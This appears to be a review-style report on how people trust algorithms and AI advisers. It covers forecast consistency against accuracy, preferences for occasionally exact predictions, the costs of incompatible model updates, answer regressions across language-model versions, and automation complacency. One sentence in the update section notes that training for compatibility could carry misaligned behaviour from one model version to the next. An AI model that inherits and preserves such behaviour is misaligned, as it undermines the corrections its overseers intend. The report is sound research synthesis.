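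However, participants watching the model in Study 1 had no obvious way to tell whether its next forecast would be nearly right or off by 40 percentiles. They may have rejected a system that was consistent but hard to predict. The study did not offer them a system with a steady error that they could learn and subtract, like the garage's extra 3 days.

Algorithm appreciation might come partly from people expecting algorithms to be consistent. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, most described a calculation, a formula or a step-by-step procedure, and one wrote that it should give the same result for the same input "exactly and consistently". People who think of algorithms this way might trust them because they expect consistency, but they might equally expect accuracy, and the experiments did not separate the two. A language model that changes its answer when someone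 repeats a question doesn't fit that respondent's definition.

People can trust a chatbot without being able to predict it. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it named a figure, it suggested £36.70 on average, apparently because it adapted to what each user wanted. Anyone who had tested it with the direct question would have badly misjudged its advice. Participants still rated it highly trustworthy, but each had only one conversation with it, so they had no chance to notice the difference.

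Understanding an algorithm might make its behaviour easier to foresee, and there is some evidence that people value understanding. Sunstein and Gaffe describe a program that predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than the person's friends and family could. People were more willing to use it once they better understood how it worked. This understanding may have helped them foresee the program's choices or just made it seem more competent. But people who think they know how an algorithm works may also be more inclined to overrule it.

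The clearest finding in this literature is that people judge an algorithm harshly when they see it make mistakes. This could lead them to prefer a predictable system if they forgive mistakes they expected, or an accurate one if they only count mistakes. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would need to compare two advisers of the same kind, one with smaller errors and the other with errors that are easier to foresee.

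## Experiments that set consistency against accuracy

Experiments that vary consistency and accuracy separately suggest that people value both, but usually value accuracy more if they learn the right answer. When two forecasting models have the same average error, people tend to prefer the less predictable one because it is sometimes exactly right.

### Forecasts that change and forecasts that are wrong

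Weather forecasters often have to choose between consistency and accuracy, because the forecast for a given day usually improves as that day approaches. They sometimes hold back an update for fear that changing the forecast will reduce the public's trust. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020), Burgeno and Joslyn tested whether that fear is justified.

The participants were psychology students who advised imaginary schools on whether to close for snow. In each of 24 rounds, they saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall. They were told to advise closing if they expected six inches or more. They lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for keeping one open when six inches fell. Leftover points were worth money. After learning how much snow had fallen, participants rated their trust in that week's forecasts on a six-point scale.

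A pair of forecasts counted as consistent if Monday's and Tuesday's numbers matched, and as accurate if Tuesday's number matched the snowfall. If 6 inches fell, a forecast that had risen from 4 inches to 6 was inconsistent but accurate, while one that had stayed at 4 inches was consistent but inaccurate. In the rounds that Burgeno and Joslyn analysed, consistent and inconsistent forecasts were equally likely to be accurate, and every inaccurate forecast was off by two inches and pointed to the wrong advice.

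They ran the experiment three times, with different students each time. The table gives the loss of trust from each fault as Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of effect size, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. The last two columns give average trust in the two kinds of forecast a forecaster might have to choose between.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of inconsistency | Effect of inaccuracy | Trust if changed but right | Trust if unchanged but wrong |
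|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Inaccuracy reduced trust more than inconsistency did in every experiment. Participants also rated forecasts that changed and were right higher than forecasts that stayed the same and were wrong, although the difference in the third experiment could be due to chance. The forecasts in this comparison used the same numbers of inches in all three experiments, so combining the results is reasonable. Across all 683 participants, the average difference is about 0.2 points on the six-point scale, a modest advantage for accuracy. Participants never had to choose between forecasters, so the ratings can't show whether this advantage would make anyone switch.

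In the first experiment, consistency made no significant difference when the forecast was wrong. But the changes in those rounds were only one inch and never altered the advice. For example, a forecast might go from 4 inches to 5, both of which meant staying open, before 7 inches fell. In the second experiment, every change was two inches, and in the third, every change also crossed the six-inch line. The effect of inconsistency was largest in the third experiment, where it was significant even for wrong forecasts. Burgeno and Joslyn base their conclusions mainly on that experiment.

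The wrong forecasts in the third experiment are also the best evidence in the series that people value consistency for its own sake. Usually a changed forecast is also less accurate, because at least one of its two numbers must be wrong. But in these rounds, the changed forecasts had been right on Monday. For example, the forecast fell from 7 inches to 5, and then 7 inches fell. Participants trusted these forecasts less (2.89) than forecasts that were wrong on both days (3.11). They may have disliked the inconsistency itself, or been annoyed that the forecaster had abandoned the right answer.

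Participants also rated their trust before learning the outcome, and inconsistency had a smaller effect then (0.17, 0.24 and 0.39 in the three experiments). If people treat consistency as a sign of skill, it should matter most at that point, when they don't yet know the right answer. Each fictional forecasting service was either consistent or inconsistent in all six rounds, but trust in the inconsistent ones generally did not decline over the rounds. Participants seem to have judged each forecast separately rather than forming a view of the service, though six rounds may be too few to form one.

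Participants relied on the updated forecasts even when they trusted them less. Tuesday's forecast had at least six times as much influence on their own estimates as Monday's. They also treated a change as a warning. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was for 4 inches, they closed the school 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% of the time if it had not.

These reactions make sense if people assume the second forecast uses newer data. A language model that names a different winner when someone repeats a legal question has no new data to justify the change, so users might judge it more harshly than these participants judged the forecasters.

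### Realistic forecasts and disagreeing forecasters

The errors and changes in these experiments were small and uniform. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust and Decision-Making* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) describes a more realistic test, which used 130 pairs of forecasts based on those for a snowstorm in the eastern United States in February 2017. A new group of 398 students gave the same kind of advice. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%. Each inch of change between the two forecasts reduced those odds by about 7%, so inconsistency slightly increased trust.

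One likely reason is that most of the changes were good. In 61% of the inconsistent pairs the forecast rose, and in 72% of those cases more snow fell than even the second forecast predicted. Only 31% of the changes crossed the six-inch threshold, compared with all of them in the third experiment of 2020. People may mind a change mainly when it reverses what they should do.

Burgeno and Joslyn also suggest that people take a change as a sign that the forecast is uncertain, so they are less disappointed if it turns out wrong. Stating the uncertainty outright had a similar effect. The half of participants who also saw the probability of six inches or more trusted the forecasts more. Each inch of error raised their odds of a lower rating by 13%, compared with 17% for participants who saw only the number of inches. The probabilities probably have to be reliable to have this effect, because adding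 them made no difference in the first experiment of 2020, where six inches or more fell half the time whatever the stated probability.

Changed forecasts may even have improved decisions. Participants lost 2 points for closing and 6 for wrongly staying open, so closing was the better choice whenever the chance of six inches of snow was above one third. Most of their mistakes were staying open when they should have closed. After a forecast changed, they closed more often and made slightly better decisions. Part of this improvement may be due to the particular storm, because large changes tended to come with a high chance of heavy snow.

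People also face inconsistency when two sources disagree. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn, in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions* (2021), showed 349 students forecasts from two services at once. Before participants knew the outcome, they trusted a service less if the other disagreed with it (2.95 against 3.11) and were less confident in their own decision (2.93 against 3.27). After they knew the outcome, disagreement had no significant overall effect on trust, but accuracy had a very large effect. Trust was 3.51 after a correct forecast and 2.40 after a wrong one.

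After learning that a service was wrong, participants trusted it slightly more if the other service had disagreed with it (2.49) than if both had made the same mistake (2.31). Su and colleagues suggest that disagreement had prepared participants for an error. Agreement between advisers seems to reassure people until they find out whether the advice was right. A bank gets no such feedback on the loans it refuses, so it might stay reassured indefinitely. However, the participants learned the right answer at the end of every round, so even their earlier ratings came from people used to feedback. Consistency might matter more to people who never get feedback.

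### Why people gamble on being exactly right

A preference for accuracy can mean different things, depending on how much worse people consider a large error than a small one. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, describes this with a penalty function, which relates the size of an error to how bad people consider it. His 16 studies suggest that people mind the first unit of error most and each additional unit less than the one before.

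His example is a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with high numbers more common. The mean of its outputs is 3.2, the median is 4 and the mode, or most common number, is 5. To choose a single number as a forecast, let $e$ be the distance between the forecast and the outcome, and let $p(e)$ be the probability of an error of that size. If the penalty for an error is $e^\alpha$, the best forecast is the one that minimises

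$$\sum_e p(e)\, e^\alpha$$

The best forecast depends on $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 2$, the penalty is the squared error and the best forecast is the mean, 3.2. If $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is the absolute error and the best forecast is the median, 4. If $\alpha$ is below about 0.22, the best forecast is the mode, 5. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the penalty becomes the same for every error, so the best forecast is the one most likely to be exactly right. A forecast of 3.2 can never be exactly right, because the generator produces only whole numbers.

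The same function shows when someone would prefer a steady small error. Suppose one forecaster is always off by 1, while another is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Both are off by 1 on average, but their expected penalties are

$$\text{steady: } 1^\alpha = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{erratic: } \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2^\alpha = 2^{\alpha-1}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the erratic forecaster's penalty is 2, so the steady one is better. With $\alpha = 1$, they tie. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the erratic forecaster's penalty is about 0.71, so it is better. Anyone whose $\alpha$ is below 1 will choose the erratic forecaster, even though its mean squared error is twice as large and they can't tell whether its next forecast will be perfect or off by 2.

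Dietvorst tested whether people's penalties for error have this shape. He had about 250 people rate how happy they would be with errors of different sizes when predicting the number of spotted petals on a flower. An error of 1 lowered their happiness by 2.30 points on a nine-point scale compared with a perfect prediction, and each further unit of error lowered it by at most 0.95. For a bet on a die roll, the first unit lowered happiness by 5.25 points and each later unit by at most 0.20, perhaps because people are used to bets that either win or lose.

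In another study, 250 people saw how many spotted petals earlier flowers had. The numbers had the same mean, median and mode as in the random number example, and 68% predicted that the next flower would have 5. When a similar group chose between three models, 61% picked the one that predicted the mode, 26% the one that predicted the median and 13% the one that predicted the mean. But participants earned nothing for a good prediction, and some may have taken "predict" to mean naming the most likely outcome.

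### Paid choices between steady and erratic models

Choices with money at stake are better evidence. In three further studies, participants watched two models make nine or ten predictions, saw the right answers, and then picked one model to make a prediction that determined their bonus.

| Study | Participants | Errors of the model that was never exact | Errors of the model that was sometimes exact | Average errors | Chose the sometimes exact model |
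|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 505 | 1 eight times, 8 once | 0 eight times, 9 once | 1.8 and 1.0 | 87% |
| 3b | 502 | Between 1 and 7 | 0 six times, then 3, 7 and 11 | 3.2 and 2.3 | 87% |
| 3c | 504 | 1 every time | 0 twice, 4 four times, 8 four times | 1.0 and 4.8 | 8% |

In Study 3b, participants lost one cent of their bonus for each unit of squared error. The model that was never exact would have earned them about $1.07 on average, but most people chose the other model, which would have earned them $1.01.

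In all three studies, the model that was never exact had the lower mean squared error. Most people in 3a and 3b chose the other model, which was less accurate by that measure. But in every study most people chose the model with the smaller average error, as someone who minded every unit of error equally would. These studies therefore don't show that people mind the first unit most. Study 3c does show that most people won't accept much larger errors for an occasional perfect answer.

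Study 3d separates the two explanations because its models had the same average error. In 20 practice rounds, 501 participants predicted the output of an imaginary number machine and saw a model's predictions and the right answers. They then chose between their own prediction and the model's for a bonus. The model was always off by 1 for half of the participants, while for the rest it was right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Both models would have earned an average bonus of 90 cents and did much better than the participants, who were off by 1.77 on average. Of the participants who saw the steady model, 36% chose it, compared with 51% of those who saw the erratic one. Dietvorst also found that people preferred the erratic model when they chose directly between the two.

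This result counts against the idea that people generally prefer predictable systems. The steady model did no worse on average and its performance was completely predictable, but fewer people wanted it. However, its answers were too high or too low at random, so participants couldn't correct them the way a garage customer can correct System A's estimates by subtracting 3 days. The steady model might have been more popular if its answers had always been 1 too high, because participants could then have adjusted them.

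It is also unclear how strongly people prefer exact answers. If the penalty is $e^\alpha$, predicting 5 spotted petals requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.22, while choosing the steady model in Study 3c requires an $\alpha$ above about 0.13. If the same function applied to both tasks, at least 60% of people would need to have an $\alpha$ between those two values. More likely, people's penalties vary with the task. Dietvorst uses this function only as an illustration.

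A preference for risk could also explain some algorithm aversion. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) found in nine studies with 4,820 participants that people preferred forecasting methods with more variable performance, all else being equal. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes an experiment in which participants paid extra for a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast, even though it was no better on average and didn't raise their expected earnings.

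In other experiments, researchers made the outcome harder to predict, so even the best possible algorithm was exactly right less often. Participants then became more likely to rely on their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. According to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst describes human forecasters as "a little worse on average, but they could do anything". On this account, human unpredictability is part of what attracts people who choose a human over an algorithm, because it offers the chance of a perfect answer.

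People may therefore value accuracy in general less than the weather experiments suggest. Accurate forecasts in the 2020 experiments were exactly right, so participants were comparing no error with some error, and people seem to mind that difference more than further increases in error. The advantage of accuracy might have been smaller if they had compared errors of two inches with errors of four.

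### Advice from several AI systems

The forecasts in these experiments came from fictional weather services and simple models. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used AI advisers that gave reasons in ordinary language. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want a second date. They made a first prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and made a final decision. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

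Participants made more accurate decisions with three AIs than with one, but using five did not improve accuracy further. When the AIs largely agreed, participants relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused participants.

Some reliance on agreement is reasonable. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that they all agree is

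$$0.7^3 + 0.3^3 = 0.343 + 0.027 = 0.37$$

When they agree, they are right about 93% of the time (0.343/0.37). But the AIs in this experiment had learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some errors, which would make their agreement less reliable. Participants could see that the AIs agreed but not how much their errors overlapped. In Tsuchiya and Baba's description, each round ended with the final decision, so participants had no right answer to check the AIs against. That may be why agreement influenced them more than it influenced students who had just learned how much snow fell.

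The experiments also differ in what they count as consistency. For a weather service, it means keeping the same forecast for two days, and for a panel of AIs, it means agreeing with each other. Neither is the same as predictability, which users may misjudge, as participants did in Kandul and colleagues' spaceship experiment. Someone who wants a predictable AI could therefore choose one that only seems predictable, and give up accuracy without getting any better at foreseeing its mistakes.

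## Experiments on updates to an AI that people already know

People who use an AI system for long enough often learn where it fails, but an update can make that knowledge out of date. A new version with fewer mistakes may then lead to worse decisions, because its users are still checking for the old version's mistakes.

### The assembly-line game

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the change and may accept those mistakes.

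The researchers tested this with an online game. Players inspected objects on an assembly line and decided whether each was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer or do the task themselves, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The right answers were random, so nobody could get better at spotting defects. But Marvin's mistakes followed a rule that players could learn from the result of each round. For example, Marvin might fail only on objects that were both blue and square.

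The game lasted 150 rounds. Marvin began with 80% accuracy, and an update at round 75 raised this to 85%. Players received one of three kinds of update:

- **Same pattern:** Marvin's mistakes stayed within the same category of objects.
- **Compatible:** Marvin was still right wherever it had been right before. If it used to fail on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares.
- **Incompatible:** Marvin failed on some objects that it used to get right.

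Compatible updates improved players' results. Players with the incompatible update did worse than players with no update, even though the update made Marvin more accurate. Their results dropped after the change, then settled as they learned the new pattern. Hatherley (2025) points out in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that even a temporary drop could be dangerous in a hospital.

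### What an unnoticed change costs

The game's pay table explains why the incompatible update did so much damage.

| | Player accepts Marvin's answer | Player does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin is right | +4 cents | 0 |
| Marvin is wrong | −16 cents | 0 |

The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from the experiment. A player who accepts every answer earns, on average,

$$0.80 \times 4 - 0.20 \times 16 = 0 \text{ cents a round at 80\% accuracy}$$

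$$0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1 \text{ cent a round at 85\% accuracy}$$

An expert who knows exactly where the 80%-accurate Marvin fails does those rounds alone and accepts Marvin's answers in the rest, which earns 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round. Knowing where Marvin fails therefore adds much more to earnings than the extra accuracy does.

Now suppose the update fixes all the old mistakes, and the new ones all fall where Marvin used to be right. An expert who doesn't notice still does the old 20% of rounds personally, although Marvin would now get them right. In the other 80%, the expert accepts everything. Marvin is right in 65% of all rounds and wrong in 15%, so the expert earns

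$$0.65 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 0.2 \text{ cents a round}$$

A newcomer who accepted everything would earn five times as much.

Learning the new pattern would raise the expert's pay to 3.4 cents per round, 0.2 cents more than before the update. Each round of confusion costs 3 cents, which takes 15 rounds of perfect play to recover. Over the last 75 rounds, the expert would have earned 240 cents with the old Marvin. With the updated Marvin, the first new mistake comes after about seven rounds on average, and even an expert who could work out the whole new pattern from that one mistake would earn about 234 cents. That expert would need about 107 rounds to break even on the update, and anyone who learned more slowly would need longer.

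These results depend on the large penalty, which the researchers chose to imitate high-stakes decisions. If a wrong acceptance cost only 1 cent, a player could accept every recommendation from the new Marvin and earn 3.25 cents a round, slightly more than the expert earned with the old one. When the penalty for mistakes is small, users can switch to the more accurate version.

### Measuring compatibility and training for it

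Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old version's right answers with a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new mistakes. In the illustration, the old Marvin was right in 80% of all rounds, and the old and new versions were both right in 65% of all rounds, so the score is 65/80, or about 0.81.

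The researchers trained one version of a model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 to see how models score when they aren't trained for compatibility. They did this for three kinds of prediction and two kinds of model.

| Prediction | Logistic regression (a simple formula) | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | 0.66 | 0.63 |
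| Will a patient die in hospital? | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The second version performed better overall in all six cases, yet every score was below 0.81. In the worst case, the second version got wrong 60% of the answers that the first version had got right. A model trained on 200 examples probably gets many answers right by luck, so updates to more mature systems may score higher.

Developers can raise the score by adding a penalty during training. A model normally learns by reducing its loss $L$, a number that grows as its answers get worse. The researchers instead used

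$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

where $D$ is the same loss, counted only for cases the old version got right, and $\lambda_c$ sets how much compatibility matters. If $\lambda_c = 2$, a mistake on one of those cases counts three times as much as any other mistake. With this penalty, the researchers could make updates noticeably more compatible at little cost in accuracy, but very high compatibility cost much more.

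They also tried a penalty for disagreeing with the old version, whether or not it was right. This makes the new version copy mistakes. Suppose a patient died, but the old version had given death a probability of only 10%. If the new version gives death a probability of $q$, its total loss for this patient is

$$-\ln q - \lambda_c\left[0.1\ln q + 0.9\ln(1-q)\right]$$

The first term pulls $q$ towards 1, the truth, and the second pulls it towards 0.1, the old prediction. The loss is smallest at

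$$q = \frac{1 + 0.1\lambda_c}{1 + \lambda_c}$$

With $\lambda_c = 4$, $q$ is 0.28, so the new version also predicts that the patient will live. The same process could carry misaligned behaviour from one version to the next.

In a stricter variant, the new version imitated the old one only where the old one was right. This avoided copying wrong answers but still copied the old version's uncertainty about right ones. Both kinds of imitation worked less well than the simple penalty for new mistakes.

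The score treats all new mistakes alike, but a new mistake misleads only users who trusted the AI on that kind of case. A doctor who sees only children is unaffected if the AI gets worse on elderly patients. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adapts the penalty to individual users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy on average, though the benefit varied widely between users.

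Hatherley raises two further difficulties. Hospitals update their models partly because their patients change, and a model that has to preserve its old answers can't adapt as well. The score also requires knowing which answers were right, and for some conditions, such as sepsis, doctors have no agreed definition or test.

### Right answers that turn wrong in language models

New versions of language models also get some questions wrong that the old version got right. The best current evidence comes from *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026), which compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Xu and Wu asked each model the same 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse if the share of right answers changed by at least 20 percentage points between models and the change was unlikely to be due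 to chance.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
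| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even where the average score rose, the models' answers got reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. These figures are probably higher than in everyday use, because Xu and Wu chose tests that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models. They also studied only one company's models.

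A user who asks a question once before an update and once after it would have trouble spotting these changes. Xu and Wu picked one answer at random from each version and found 175 cases, across all their comparisons, in which a right answer had turned wrong. Only 87 of these were reliable losses, and the check missed the other 115 of the 202 reliable losses. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a similar problem with smaller models. Asking once missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not.

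Some losses matter only to certain users. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 at following instructions, but the gap almost disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in formatting. A person reading the answers might not care, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes similar problems in a small manual check of Claude models. One version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and others added explanations to answers that should have contained only code.

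The effect of an update can also depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with those of human judges. On one set of queries, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% under one prompt but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. Someone who had tuned the first prompt to the older model would have had good reason to keep that model.

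In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates to small open models. They report the share of questions the old version answered correctly that the new version got wrong, and subtracting this share from 1 gives a compatibility score. On a difficult multiple-choice test, the share was 25% to 29%, for scores between 0.71 and 0.75. On school mathematics, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. After one update, a model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth named the howler monkey instead.

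Lucky guesses inflate some of these losses. If two versions both guess at random on yes-or-no questions, about 25% of all the questions will go from right to wrong without any loss of knowledge. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this when they compare models before and after further training. They still find losses, mostly low to moderate.

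### Ways to keep the old right answers

The best-known method for language models is *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), from Apple, which trains a small add-on for the new model. Training moves the add-on's predictions closer to the new model's where it predicts the next word correctly, and closer to the old model's where it doesn't. For an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this reduced the share of questions that only the old model got right from 10.3% to 6.1% on a language-understanding test. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, perhaps because the add-on combined knowledge from both models. The method had much less effect when one version was far more accurate than the other, and in one such case the share of newly wrong answers rose slightly.

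This training can also preserve the old model's mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that a new model that can't give the right answer should at least stay consistent with the old one, because users may have found ways to cope with a familiar mistake. The assembly-line game partly supports this argument, since a mistake the expert knew about cost nothing and a new one cost 16 cents. But users who never learned about the old mistake gain nothing from keeping it. The researchers acknowledge that the method could pass on the old model's biases, but they did not test whether it does.

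Other methods have had mixed results:

- **Sending risky questions back to the old model:** Sheng and Lu tried this with the 10% of questions that seemed most likely to have got worse. It raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one of three tests and made almost no difference in the other two, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right.
- **Merging the two versions:** Harmon and colleagues found that combining models did not reliably prevent losses.
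- **Protecting old categories:** *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with models that sort things into categories. It helps a model keep a clear separation between the categories it already knows when developers add new ones, but the model may learn the new ones less well.

Organisations can also test a new version on their own tasks before they switch, as *Test Before You Deploy* recommends. Testing doesn't prevent losses, but it lets them warn users or keep the old version for some tasks.

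### Whether people notice a bad update

Users can protect themselves from a bad update only if they recognise it. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people can do this. They had 280 participants use a simple game in which an AI agent collected coloured balls and avoided lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software produced an updated agent from these corrections. Most participants saw the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

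Some participants watched both agents on the board they had just corrected. When an update made the agent worse overall, these participants chose correctly only 42% of the time, accepting most of the harmful updates. Others watched the agents on a board where the agents' scores differed most, and chose correctly 73% of the time. Replaying the familiar board helped people judge how the agent would do on that board, but helped little with other boards.

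If anything, these participants were too willing to accept a new version. That counts against the idea that people generally prefer to keep an AI they know, but these participants had known this one for only a few minutes. They may also have assumed that their own corrections had helped. In a group that received every update automatically, 65% of updates improved the agent overall, so optimism was often justified.

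Nobody seems to have repeated the 2019 experiment with a language model. The studies of updates that turn right answers wrong measure the models, not the people who use them. Echterhoff and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues to explain why such changes might confuse users, but did not test any users.

The effect could be weaker with a chatbot. Marvin's mistakes followed a rule as simple as "blue and square", and players saw the result of every round. Few people know a chatbot's weaknesses that precisely, so an update makes less of their knowledge outdated. Someone who already accepts everything a chatbot says only gains from better accuracy.

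But even a few new mistakes can hurt users who do have a good mental model. In the assembly-line game, new mistakes in just 5% of rounds would cut an unsuspecting expert's pay from 3.2 cents to 2.2. Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right, so they might take much longer to adjust than Marvin's players.

The 2019 experiment shows that an expert can have a good reason to keep a less accurate system, at least until they have had time to learn the new one. It doesn't show which version people would choose, because players had to use the Marvin they were given. Users have protested when a company replaced a chatbot they knew, but they may have had reasons other than knowing where it made mistakes.

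## Experiments on whether people notice steady errors

Players of the assembly-line game could learn Marvin's mistakes because they saw the result of every round. Outside the laboratory, people often never learn the result, or they have other things to watch. To notice a mistake, they have to look at the case and then recognise that the answer is wrong:

$$\text{share of mistakes noticed} = a \times g$$

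Here $a$ is the share of mistakes a person looks at, and $g$ is the share of those that they recognise. A busy operator might look at only 30% of a machine's mistakes but recognise every one they look at. A chatbot user might read every answer but recognise only 30% of the wrong ones. Both notice 30% of the mistakes. A lighter workload would help the operator, while the chatbot user needs to see the right answers.

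### Looking away from a steady machine

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the classic experiment on attention, in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants were supposed to catch those themselves.

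The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed high or stayed low throughout. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people using the one with alternating reliability.

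The constant condition included both the low and the high level of reliability, and the alternating routine spent half its time at each. Steadiness itself therefore seems to have made people check less, since the alternating routine wasn't simply a less reliable machine. In another experiment from 1993, May and colleagues found that people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the monitoring by hand, so low reliability apparently doesn't fully restore vigilance.

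In the flight simulation, the routine failed at a steady rate, but the set-up gave participants no way to tell which malfunction it would miss next, so in this report's terms it was stable but not predictable.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They could recognise a malfunction, so the problem was that they had been paying attention to the steering and the fuel instead.

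Looking away from a reliable machine can be sensible. Suppose an operator loses 1 point in steering errors by glancing at the gauges and 50 points by missing a malfunction. A glance is worthwhile only if the chance of catching a malfunction they would otherwise miss is above 2%. Complacency means checking less often than the machine's failures warrant, and people easily become complacent if they decide how often to check while the machine is working well and never revise that decision.

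A related tendency is automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's advice instead of looking at the evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, and errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both tendencies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that both experts and beginners become complacent, mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it.

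FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Lee and colleagues failed in 2021 to reproduce the results of a well-known 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, which used a simulated pasteurising plant. That experiment was about trust rather than the detection of failures, so the failed replication doesn't undermine the 1993 result, but it is a reason for caution about how closely trust follows a machine's performance.

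People also notice some kinds of error more easily than others. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people supervise several automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse under a heavy workload. Misses are harder to notice because the display looks the same as it does when there is nothing to report, while a false alarm draws attention. If a system's errors are all misses, they could therefore go unnoticed for much longer than the same number of false alarms.

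### Noticing that a system has got worse

People can also fail to notice a change in a system they are watching closely. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. Participants first got used to an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time. In the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked the individual outputs and pressed a button when they thought the aid had got worse.

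After 100 trials, it took a fall of 4.6 points before half of participants would report a decline in the 90% aid, compared with 2.5 points for the 75% aid. This looks as if a good record makes people blind to later failures. The researchers' fitted curves allow a closer look. For a typical participant, they imply the following chances of having pressed the button by the end:

| Fall in reliability | Aid that began at 75% | Aid that began at 90% |
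|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the weaker aid were quicker to report a decline partly because they often reported one when nothing had changed. A 5-point fall in accuracy raised the chance of a report by 37 points for the weaker aid and by 46 points for the better one. Such a fall should also be easier to detect in the better aid because its error count varies less by chance. In 100 trials, a 90% accurate aid makes 10 errors on average, give or take 3, so 15 errors stand out. A 75% accurate aid makes 25, give or take about 4, so 30 errors stand out less. Users of the better aid seem to have detected the decline at least as well, but to have waited for stronger evidence before reporting it.

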